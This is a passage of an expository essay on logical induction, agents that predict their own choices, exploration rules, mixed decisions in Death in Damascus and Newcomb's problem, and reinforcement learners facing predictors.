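Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so anyone who obeys them must be as sure of a true claim about the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. For someone who hasn't computed the digit, 10% would be a more sensible probability.

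Philosophers have known about this problem since at least 1950. One response is to drop the requirement until somebody has proved that A implies B, but this leaves open what probabilities a reasoner should use before the proof is found.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues answer with an imaginary stock market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. The traders are programs that place orders based on the prices. On day n, each must choose its trading strategy within a time limit that is some fixed power of n, so the limit grows each day but still rules out very slow calculations.

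A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some way of calling sentences true or false that fits what the theorem prover has proved so far. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. If the theorem prover proved the sentence on day 10, the trader would have risked at most 5 dollars, and it would gain 50 cents every day from then on.

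A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Buying ten shares of each costs 5 dollars in total, and together the shares must be worth at least 10 dollars.

A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run one. Their program gives each trader a budget and combines the traders into one large trader, including more of them each day. It then chooses prices at which the combined trader has essentially nothing to gain. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, as long as the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices. In defensive forecasting, the forecaster likewise announced a probability at which the gambler's stake was zero, but a logical inductor's traders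 can bet on every sentence of mathematics.

The program is far too slow to use, and there is no computable bound on how long its prices take to become reasonable, so the guarantees below describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues also concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that how it updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

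### Facts that look random

Suppose a slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. On day n, traders can bet on the sentence "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n", which is quick to write down even if the program would take centuries to run. After enough days, each new sentence will be priced close to a dollar, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying the sentences cheaply and waiting for them to be proved. The prices of bets on the three individual outputs will also add up to about a dollar. An agent's decision routine is a program too, so the inductor can learn about it in the same way, without running it.

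If no trader can find a pattern in which of the three outputs occurs, the inductor uses the outputs' frequencies as their probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues make the absence of a pattern precise by defining pseudorandomness relative to the reasoner. Their definition applies to a sequence of sentences, each of which the theorem prover will eventually settle. A selection rule picks sentences from the sequence using only quick calculations and the market's prices. It may pick a sentence partially, by giving it a weight between 0 and 1, and its weights must vary continuously with the prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every rule that keeps selecting forever, the share of true sentences among those selected approaches p. The section on computational hardness explains a related definition from complexity theory.

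If a sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, the price of its nth sentence on day n approaches p. Suppose instead that the price kept falling below p − ε for some positive ε. A trader could buy on those days. Choosing days by their low price is a selection rule, so a fraction p of the trader's shares would pay out, for an average profit of at least ε per share. The trader could also bound its possible losses by holding at most one unsettled share at a time, so it would exploit the market. If the price kept rising above p + ε, a trader could profit by selling.

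For example, suppose the nth sentence is the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7. The Ackermann function gives the digit's position, and it grows so fast that its value for n = 4 is too long to write out. If these digits are hard to predict, the inductor will assign each sentence a probability of about 10% until the theorem prover settles it.

### Sentences about their own price

The inductor is a program, so mathematical sentences can also describe its prices. Gödel's diagonal lemma, the logical counterpart of the recursion theorem, provides a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Similarly, Dawid's adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2.

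The price of this sentence must approach 80 cents as n grows. If the price were 70 cents or less on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on those days, and a trader who bought it would gain at least 30 cents each time, once the theorem prover had established the price. If the price were 90 cents or more on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days, and a trader who sold it would keep at least 90 cents each time. Either trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any gap, however small, and any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1.

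On any given day, though, the price is either below 80 cents or not, and anyone who saw the exact price would know whether the sentence was true. The traders can't exploit this because their orders must vary continuously with the price. A trader that buys eagerly just below 80 cents has to buy almost as eagerly at 80 cents, where the sentence is false. The smooth tests of the previous section protected deterministic forecasters in the same way.

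Garrabrant and colleagues compare this uncertainty to a situation in which a friend can read your beliefs with a brain scanner. The friend asks what probability you assign to the claim "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, you should expect it to be false, and vice versa. Your belief ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%.

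#### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

An earlier result had this feature. In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then state "this sentence is not true". Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a 2013 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

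Their system assigns a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about those probabilities. Requiring the system to always know its probabilities exactly would be inconsistent, so they require only that if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

Let G be the sentence "the system assigns G a probability below 1/2". If the system assigned G a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that this probability is between 0.3 and 0.5. It would then be certain of G, so the probability would have to be 1. If it assigned G a probability of 0.6, it would be certain that G is false, so the probability would have to be 0. The only value left is 1/2. The system is then certain that the probability of G is between 0.499 and 0.501, or any closer limits on either side of 1/2, but it gives even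 odds on whether the probability is below 1/2. From outside the system, we can see that the probability is exactly 1/2, so G is false.

The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem and doesn't provide a way to compute the probabilities. The idea later helped inspire reflective oracles, which handle the same problem by answering at random on ties. A logical inductor is computable, but on any given day it can only estimate its own prices, with a margin of error that shrinks toward zero as the days pass.

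### Predicting oneself and doing the opposite

Scott Garrabrant has used these results to design agents that consult their own predictions. The simplest one does the opposite of what it expects:

```
defy(n):
    q = price on day n of "defy(n) returns left"
    if q < 1/2:
        return "left"
    else:
        return "right"
```

This is the threshold rule, which has no fixed point. But q must still approach 1/2, because "`defy(n)` returns left" is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents, so the trading argument applies. The forecasts come so close to the threshold that the inductor can't predict which side they will fall on. Replacing 1/2 in the program with another threshold p makes q approach p. An agent can therefore go left with probability 0.8, as judged by its own inductor, without flipping a coin.

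The agent's choices need not resemble a series of coin tosses. Garrabrant points out that the proportion of lefts must come arbitrarily close to 1/2 again and again, both over all rounds and over any easily computed subset of them, but that it doesn't have to converge to 1/2. For example, the agent might go left in every round from the thousandth to the millionth.

*Logical Induction* has a similar example, with sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a group are true if one very distant digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence, but if one huge group turns out to be true, the inductor will have given even odds to a long run of truths. Traders can't correct the prices during such a run until they learn how its earlier sentences turned out. For `defy`, the theorem prover first has to redo the inductor's calculation,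 and by then the run may be over. However, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's average error approaches zero on rounds spaced so widely that traders can learn each result before the next round.

The agent is also unpredictable only to reasoners with limited time. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who could run the inductor and compare q with 1/2 before moving would win every round.

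### Actions the agent never takes

Garrabrant's next agent tries to win, not just to surprise itself. It estimates its probability of winning if it goes left and if it goes right, then chooses the direction with the higher estimate. To get the estimate for left, it divides the price of "I go left and win" by the price of "I go left".

Suppose going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The agent should go left, but it may go right forever. If it never goes left, "I go left" and "I go left and win" are both false, so both prices approach zero. The agent estimates its chance of winning on the left by dividing the second price by the first, and that ratio can be anything. If "I go left" costs $0.0001, the estimate is 0 when "I go left and win" costs nothing, and 1 when it also costs $0.0001. A trader who knows that left always wins can correct a low estimate by selling "I go left"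 and buying "I go left and win", but it gains at most a hundredth of a cent. As the prices fall toward zero, such gains may never add up to more than a few dollars, so the market can keep the bad estimate without being exploitable.

A deterministic agent can be uncertain about its next action even if it knows exactly how its world works. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent has its own source code and looks for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it can prove that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

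Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing." Suppose P has a proof short enough for the agent to find. The agent then takes the 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, it is true. This reasoning can be formalized in the agent's proof system, and by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

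Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, or a spurious counterfactual when an agent that doesn't rely on proofs makes the same mistake. Like Self-AIXI, which never makes the investment, the agent never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. Thinking for longer doesn't help the proof-based agent, because the spurious proof is valid.

Searching for short proofs first helps when the world is simple, because the legitimate proof that the 10-dollar bill is worth 10 dollars is then the shortest. But legitimate proofs get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, while spurious ones hardly do.

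It isn't enough for the agent to be slightly unsure of what it will do. Imagine an agent that always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can estimate what would happen if it went right, but the estimate is about a damaged agent that would probably do other harmful things. If the agent keeps going left because of that estimate, its reasoning is flawed.

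### Exploring by contradiction

Garrabrant's remedy is to build the trick from `defy` into the agent, so that it sometimes takes each action:

```
explore(n):
    if price of "explore(n) returns left" < ε:
        return "left"
    if price of "explore(n) returns right" < ε:
        return "right"
    otherwise return the action with the higher
        estimated probability of winning
```

This is a form of epsilon-exploration, in which an agent takes every action with at least a small probability ε. It is also a probabilistic version of Vladimir_Nesov's rule, under which an agent does the opposite of anything it proves about its next action.

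Let ε be 0.01. The price of the share "I go left" can't keep falling clearly below a cent, because the agent would go left each time and anyone who had bought the share would collect a dollar. The same is true of going right. Now suppose "I go left" costs 1 cent but "I go left and win" costs only 0.2 cents, which implies a 20% chance of winning if the agent goes left. A trader who knows that left always wins can sell the first share, buy the second and keep 0.8 cents, since the two shares always pay the same. The trader can do this every round without limit, so the estimate can't stay wrong. In this game the agent's probability of going left approaches 0.99. By that measure it wins about 99.5% of the time, and exploring accounts for the half a percent it loses.

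When Garrabrant presented the algorithm, a listener objected that an agent shouldn't need such an odd rule to have accurate beliefs. Garrabrant agreed that it was awful, but thought it was the best method available.

Another of his agents, which has the same exploration rule, estimates how likely it is to have gone left, given that it won, and copies that probability. If it starts with even odds on left and right, a win makes it twice as likely to have gone left as right, so it copies a probability of 2/3. Repeating this with a coin would raise the probability gradually, to 4/5 and then 8/9. If it instead does the copying without a coin, it goes left whenever its probability of left is lower than its probability of left given a win. By Bayes' rule, this happens exactly when going left gives the better chance of winning. So it behaves just like `explore`, and its probability of going left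 also ends up at 1 − ε.

#### Why exploration can't simply fade away

Garrabrant shows that shrinking ε to zero over time can fail for every rate that is quick to compute. This includes setting ε to 1/n on day n, even though the agent would still explore infinitely often, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

On days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, one wealthy trader claims that going left would certainly lose, and a second trader holds the price of going left on day n just above 1/n. The exploration rule then never applies on these days, and the agent goes right because left looks worthless. The first trader loses nothing, because the agent never tests its claim. The second trader keeps buying worthless shares, but only on these days, so its total loss is about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. Neither trader runs out of money, and anyone who bets against them can make only a bounded profit.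 (In games where going right may also look worthless, a third trader must hold the estimate for right just above zero, again at a bounded cost.) With a fixed ε of 0.01, the second trader would lose a cent on each of these days and eventually go broke.

An agent can still explore less and less, as long as it explores infinitely often on every subset of days that is quick to compute. Garrabrant says such an agent is possible, and that the fraction of days on which it explores approaches zero.

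#### Pseudorandomizing the choice

Vanessa Kosoy's *Stabilizing Logical Counterfactuals by Pseudorandomization* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for another kind of bounded reasoner, the optimal predictor. An optimal predictor estimates the answers to questions drawn at random from some family, and no other predictor with comparable computing resources has a noticeably smaller average error. An agent's choice is pseudorandom for this predictor if the predictor can't do better than assign each action the probability with which the agent is supposed to choose it.

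Estimates of what would follow from each action are well behaved here if there is a limit on how well the agent can predict itself. Kosoy shows how an agent can pseudorandomize its actions and proves that doing so creates this limit. If the predictor assigns every action a substantial probability, it never has to divide by a number close to zero. As with `defy`, the choice is random only relative to a predictor's resources, because the agent itself must eventually compute its action.

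### When others can predict the exploration

All these methods depend on the agent not knowing when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if it did know, it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. But an agent that explores unpredictably learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably.

Their example is an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants someone who won't steal. The interviewer may be unable to foresee an occasional theft that results from exploration, or may overlook it as an anomaly, so the agent may still be hired and find that stealing is rewarding. If it then made stealing its normal policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

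In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski asks whether an agent could explore in a way that others can predict, so that it learns what happens when it reliably takes an action. One difficulty he finds is that if the agent's own inductor can predict the exploration, its estimates for the other actions become unreliable again. Another is that in games, an agent that explores predictably may learn the wrong lesson. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates invites the other player to defect, so it learns to defect.

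To deal with the second difficulty, Demski suggests exploring over policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. In Oesterheld's version of the game, where each player takes 1 dollar or gives the other 3, suppose NicerBot adds one percentage point. If the other player cooperates with probability y, and NicerBot estimates this correctly, the other player gets

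(1 − y) + 3(y + 0.01) = 1.03 + 2y

dollars on average, for y up to 0.99. Always defecting earns 1.03 dollars, while cooperating 99% of the time earns 3.01. A player who sees that it faces NicerBot therefore has a reason to cooperate, and the agent can learn that being NicerBot pays. Demski admits that some agents built on logical inductors would defect anyway. A shrewd opponent might also defect on purpose, to teach the agent to adopt an even more generous policy.

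For the first difficulty, he proposes making the decision in two stages. The agent first chooses a policy using an inductor that has run for only a short time, with exploration that this inductor can't predict but that other players can if they have run theirs for longer. The agent then runs its own inductor for longer and uses the better forecasts to carry out the policy. NicerBot, for example, decides in the first stage to match the other player's cooperation, and estimates in the second how likely that cooperation is.

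This gives the less informed stage a lot of power. The agent should choose its policy as early as it sensibly can, but Demski says it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean. The early inductor also can't evaluate every possible policy, so someone has to choose a short list for it.

A commenter on the post describes exploration as cutting the links between an agent and anything that predicts it. In Matching Pennies the agent wants to cut the link to its opponent, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it may want a partner to foresee that it will cooperate. The commenter proposes that the agent predictably choose a policy that keeps the useful links and cuts the harmful ones. But to compare such policies, the agent needs to know what would happen under ones it has never followed, which brings back Demski's first difficulty.

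## What can a randomizing agent know about its own choice?

The agents in the previous section were uncertain about their next action because they had not finished a calculation. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin can remain uncertain about its next action even after it finishes every calculation.

Suppose an agent acts with probability 0.7, using a fresh toss of a biased coin each time. If its self-model is perfect, it knows this number. When it has to make a yes-or-no forecast, it does best by always predicting that it will act, and it is then right 70% of the time. It can also state a probability and face the same logarithmic loss as the earlier forecasters, here in nats (about 1.44 bits each). A forecast of 0.7 loses 0.357 nats when the agent acts and 1.204 when it doesn't, so the average loss is

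0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 ≈ 0.61 nats.

If an agent tosses a weighted coin to take an action with probability 0.7, its best forecast before the toss is 0.7, which has an expected log loss of 0.61 nats. A forecast of 0.5 loses 0.69 nats on average, and a forecast of 0.9 loses 0.76. A better self-model cannot reduce the loss below 0.61, so an agent that is wrong about its own action three times in ten may have nothing left to learn about how it decides. To do better, it would have to base its forecast on the result of the toss.

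### Is the seed part of the agent?

Suppose the agent drew its random bits in advance and stored them as a seed. If its self-model includes the seed, the agent is a deterministic program made slightly longer by the seed. It may be able to compute exactly what it will do, but the diagonal argument applies again if it reads that prediction before acting.

If the self-model leaves out the seed, a forecast such as 0.7 can be correct even though the agent reads it. Randomizing therefore makes self-prediction consistent, but only because the self-model omits part of what causes the act. The seed can be stored in the agent's memory or come from a coin flipped across the room, as long as the forecast can't use it.

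Like the agent itself, other predictors can work out each act if they have the seed, but only the probabilities if they don't. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues consider prediction without the seed realistic for AI systems. Such systems can at least act pseudo-randomly, and people who know their source code may still be able to predict the distribution of their acts.

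People can also use a seed they already have. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the example of deciding by whether the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know the answer until you do the sum, so until then the choice is effectively random to you. But anyone who knows your rule and your number can predict it.

### Copies with one coin or two

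Suppose two copies of an agent each choose A or B without communicating, and they win if their choices match. They win half the time if each tosses its own fair coin, but always win if they share a seed and use it in the same way.

Deterministic copies would always win too, so the seed helps only when someone is trying to predict them. Suppose A and B are meeting places, and the copies win if they meet and a pursuer goes to the other place. The pursuer knows their code but not their coin tosses, so it can work out where deterministic copies will meet, and they never win. With separate fair coins, the copies meet half the time and avoid the pursuer in half of those cases, so they win a quarter of the time. With a shared seed, they always meet, so they win half the time.

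What a copy learns from its own choice also depends on whether the copies share a random seed. If they do, a copy that finds itself about to choose A knows that the other is about to choose A too. If they toss separate coins, it learns nothing about the other's toss. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat its exact copies as entirely under its "logical control". With separate coins, the agent can control only the probabilities of its copies' choices in this sense. An agent that decides to choose A with probability 0.7 can conclude that its copy will do the same, but their choices will match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

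### Can you predict a choice while you are making it?

Some philosophers deny that an agent should assign any probability to an act while deciding whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such probabilities have no role in the decision, because people choose the act they like most, however likely it was. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates this with someone who is deciding whether to get up and thinks they will probably stay in bed. If they treat that prediction as a reason to get up, and it persuades them, they are no longer likely to stay in bed, so they no longer have that reason.

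White accepts the argument but points out that it covers only the choice being made now. If you expect to say something cruel to your mother once she is on the phone, that can be a good reason not to call her.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) also argues from betting. Suppose you prefer red wine to white, and someone offers you a ticket that pays a dollar if you choose red. You should be willing to pay any price up to a dollar, because you can buy the ticket and then choose red. If your probability for an event is the rate at which you would bet on it, you must be certain that you will choose red. But then white is no longer a serious possibility, and you have nothing to decide. Levi claims that probabilities for your own options are useless in deliberation, because using them to calculate expected values would make the principles of choice empty. He doesn't claim that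 it is incoherent to have them.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, objected to an earlier version of this argument. He argued that someone who has any doubt about choosing red after buying the ticket may not want to pay nearly a dollar for it. They may be willing to buy the ticket and choose red, but not to buy the ticket considered alone. Levi replies that a person who controls the choice of wine can choose the combination. If they have to consider the ticket alone, he argues, they are treating the wine as outside their control, and so are predicting instead of deliberating.

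Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the link between probabilities and bets. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. A bet on your own choice can similarly change what you choose. He also points out that a ban on probabilities for your own choices would rule out some probabilities for other people's choices. If you are sure that your twin will choose the same wine as you, you can't have a probability for the twin's choice without having one for your own.

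In Hájek's most relevant example, you like two wines equally and let a fair coin decide, so you are rationally required to give each a probability of 1/2. Levi could answer that you have finished deliberating between the wines and chosen to toss the coin. That seems fair, but deciding to randomize is enough for an agent to know its probabilities. If it decides to act with probability 0.7, its forecast of 0.7 follows from that decision. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) observes that a decision, like a prediction, gives you a view of your own future, but one based on your reasons for acting instead of on evidence. A randomizing agent can know its probabilities in this way, but it has to look at the coin to find out what it will do.

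The dispute over whether an agent can predict its own choice while deliberating is partly about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that deliberation does exclude prediction if probability is defined by readiness to bet, but that a trivial extension of this definition allows both. Spohn makes a more substantial claim, that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices never matter to its decision, but they do matter in a well-known problem.

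### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper devised the problem. You are in Damascus, and Death is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided to go to the city where he predicts you will be, and he is almost always right. Whichever city you are about to choose, he will probably be there, so you would be safer in the other one.

Let q be your probability of going to Aleppo, and suppose for simplicity that you are sure Death has predicted correctly. You then also give probability q to Death being in Aleppo. A causal decision theorist holds Death's location fixed when comparing the options, so fleeing gets a survival probability of 1 − q and staying gets q. Contrary to Spohn's claim, the better choice therefore depends on the probability of your own act, as in the threshold rule.

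An agent that ignores this can lose money. *Death in Damascus* describes a version in which the agent chooses a city and at the same time decides whether to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. If it assumes Death is equally likely to be in either city, without considering its own choice, it values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. After choosing, it realizes that Death is probably in the same city and that the ticket is nearly worthless. It sells the ticket back for a cent, losing 99 cents.

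Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases. An option is ratifiable if no other option looks better when you suppose you have decided on it. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. Choosing either city outright is not ratifiable, but going to each with probability 1/2 is, because you then have an even chance of surviving in either.

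The balance can fall at a probability other than 1/2. In a variant by Bell and colleagues, surviving is worth 10, meeting Death in Damascus is worth 0, and meeting him in Aleppo is worth 5. If you go to Aleppo with probability a, and Death chooses his city with the same probabilities, going to Aleppo is worth 10 − 5a on average and going to Damascus is worth 10a. These are equal at a = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average value of 6.67.

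#### Deliberating until nothing changes

Ratifiability is a test for options but doesn't explain how an agent reaches one that passes. Skyrms treats deliberation as the process by which the agent reaches it. The agent starts with some probability for each option and uses these probabilities to calculate the options' expected utilities. It then raises the probability of any option whose expected utility is above the current average, and repeats.

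The adjustment rule from Nash's 1951 proof is one way to do this. Suppose survival is worth 1 and you start out 80% likely to go to Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth 0.2, Damascus 0.8 and your current mixture 0.32. Damascus is worth 0.48 more than the mixture, so the rule lowers your probability of going to Aleppo to 0.8/1.48, or about 0.541. The next two steps lower it to 0.518 and 0.508, and further steps bring it closer to 1/2.

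In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) bases a decision theory on this process. He starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. On his view, an agent makes a mixed decision when its deliberation ends with probabilities between 0 and 1 for its options. James Joyce also has the agent deliberate until its beliefs are stable, but says it may then simply pick either city, since both look equally good.

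In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many cases the mixed-decision proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likes the general picture. But in the model, discovering that an option has a higher expected utility makes you slightly more confident that you will choose it, and he asks why that response is rational. It would be reasonable for someone who knows that they tend to do what looks best, but the size of each increase in confidence still seems arbitrary.

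#### Being unsure is different from tossing a coin

An agent without a coin can finish deliberating with probability 1/2 on each option, while Death may still know exactly where it will go. Arif Ahmed used this difference in what they know to argue against causal decision theory. In his version, which *Dicing with death* discusses, you can pay a small fee to let a coin decide where you go. Death can't predict the coin toss, so using the coin reduces your chance of dying from almost 1 to 1/2.

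Causal decision theory nevertheless seems to advise against paying. Suppose survival is worth $10 to you and the fee is $1. If you are completely undecided, you think you would have an even chance of surviving in either city, so each is worth $5. The coin also gives you an even chance, but costs a dollar, so it is worth $4. You therefore refuse the coin, choose a city yourself and almost certainly die.

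It is a mistake to assume that Death is as uncertain about your choice as you are. Death may be able to predict a choice to which you assign probability 1/2, but it can't predict the coin any better than you can. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses Ahmed's example to argue for functional decision theory, in which an agent reasons as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed, including in Death's forecast. Such an agent would pay for the coin. However, the theory requires an account of what would follow if a procedure returned something that it doesn't in fact return. The agent choosing between $5 and $10 went wrong because of the same difficulty, which the paper leaves to future work.

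#### After the coin has landed

Suppose you toss the coin and it comes up Aleppo. If Death couldn't predict the toss, the result is no evidence of where he is. You still have an even chance of avoiding him in either city, so you have no reason to follow the coin or to go against it. This is the indifference problem that mixed strategies have in games.

If you tend to look at the coin and then stay at home anyway, Death can foresee this, and the toss doesn't protect you. But Death has already chosen his city by the time the coin lands, so a causal decision theorist can't count that prediction as a reason to obey the coin. It is safer to hand over the decision in advance, for example by telling a driver to take you wherever the coin says.

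If Death *could* predict the toss, a result that sends you to Aleppo is evidence that he is there, and you will want to stay instead. An agent that uses no coin but settles on a 1/2 probability of going has the same problem when it notices that it is packing for Aleppo. Its probability of going rises above 1/2, and staying looks better again. So the mixture prevents regret only if the agent's final act gives it no new evidence about the prediction.

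### Predictors that penalize randomizing

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more than taking it alone. But if the predictor is usually right, most people who take only the opaque box get $1 million, while most who take both get only $1,000.

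People can sometimes do better by randomizing than by always making the same choice. Suppose the predictor knows their probabilities but not their coin tosses, and fills the opaque box if they are more likely than not to take it alone. Someone who takes only the opaque box with probability 0.51 is then sure of the million and gets the extra $1,000 49% of the time, for an average of $1,000,490.

Robert Nozick, who first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969, stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the person will randomize. Neal considers this restriction unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty if the person uses logarithms while deliberating.

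Neal also shows that choosing by coin changes what people know when they choose. Suppose half of people take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It predicts one box for the first group and two for the second, so it is right 80% of the time. Someone who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the opaque box is full, so their choice is no longer evidence about what is in it. If the coin comes up for one box, they have an obvious reason to ignore it and take both. But if they were always going to ignore it, they never had a 0.8 chance of taking one box, and a good predictor would have put them in the other group.

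Scott Aaronson proposes a less arbitrary way to remove the gain from randomizing. If the predictor foresees that someone will take one box with probability p, it fills the box with probability p. The person's average payoff is then 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is highest at p = 1. Someone who treats the contents as fixed will still prefer p = 0, so the original disagreement remains and neither side has a reason to randomize. However, the predictor's accuracy can fall to 1/2. This rule seems better than Nozick's because it gives people who randomize no special penalty or advantage.

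A penalty can also leave an agent with no stable choice. In an example by Schwarz, Death predicts your city correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill you at once if you end up unsure what you will do. Choosing a city gives you a 40% chance of surviving, so you should choose one. But once you have decided on one city, the other would give you a 60% chance, so neither choice is ratifiable. The mixture of the two would be stable if the sister didn't kill you for it. Schwarz thinks decision theory should provide some answer in such cases but isn't sure what it is.

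Both penalties make the payoff a discontinuous function of the agent's probabilities. Under Nozick's rule, someone who is certain to take one box gets $1 million, while someone who takes one box with probability 0.999 gets $1 on average. Kakutani's theorem therefore no longer guarantees that a stable policy exists.

### Learning from a world that predicts you

A learner may face such problems without knowing that anything is predicting it. Bell and colleagues (2021) give the example of self-driving cars. If a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, the trial may show that careful driving works well. But other drivers may start cutting these cars off once they know the cars are always careful.

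Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards and later states can depend on the agent's policy (its probabilities for each action) as well as on the action it takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p gets 10p on average when it takes one and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Its overall average is 5 + 5p, so it should always take one box.

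Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns 5 more whatever the current policy is, so if such a learner's policy converges, it will always take both and earn 5 instead of 10. More generally, they prove that if these learners' estimates become accurate and their policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. The ratifiable policy is the best one in Death in Damascus but the worst in Newcomb's problem.

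The learner may never settle, though. An epsilon-greedy learner, which takes the best-looking action except when it explores, can't converge in Death in Damascus because it never mixes evenly. If it goes to its preferred city with probability 0.9, and Death draws his city from the same probabilities, it survives only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Its preferred city then looks bad, so it switches to the other. Even if it visits both cities equally often in the long run, it doesn't benefit, because Death responds to its current probabilities.

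A softmax learner can do better. Its probability of taking an action rises smoothly with the action's estimated value, and it becomes more selective over time. In simulations of the variant where the best policy goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3, it reliably found that policy if it became selective slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which such learners almost surely never converge. They also simulated learners playing rock-paper-scissors, with a reward of 1 for winning and −10 for losing, against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities. Those learners kept moving between the three actions, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that they never converge either.

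*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that run a copy of the agent to determine what it would do in any alternative history, such as one in which it received no rewards. Bell and colleagues' environments respond only to what the agent would do if its latest observation were different.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that evaluates whole policies instead of single actions. For each policy on a list of candidates, the agent calculates the lowest expected reward it considers possible. It then samples its action from the policy for which this value is highest. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. Taking only the opaque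 box is the best policy if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and taking both is best if it is lower. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. The same method finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, where the agent has to randomize.

This avoids the learners' mistake, because a policy's value includes the effect of being predicted to follow it. But the agent has nothing to learn in these problems, as Aryal and colleagues note, because it knows all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. A learner that must discover from its rewards that something is predicting it still faces the difficulty that Bell and colleagues found.

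## How does computational hardness produce pseudorandom bits?

An agent that randomizes may need far more random bits than it can get by tossing coins. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short seed into a longer string that a given class of tests can't distinguish from coin tosses. The generators in this section rely on calculations that are too long for the tests to carry out. Similarly, someone without a pencil might assign a 50% chance to the hundreds digit of 7,919 × 6,841 being odd, because the multiplication is too long to do in their head.

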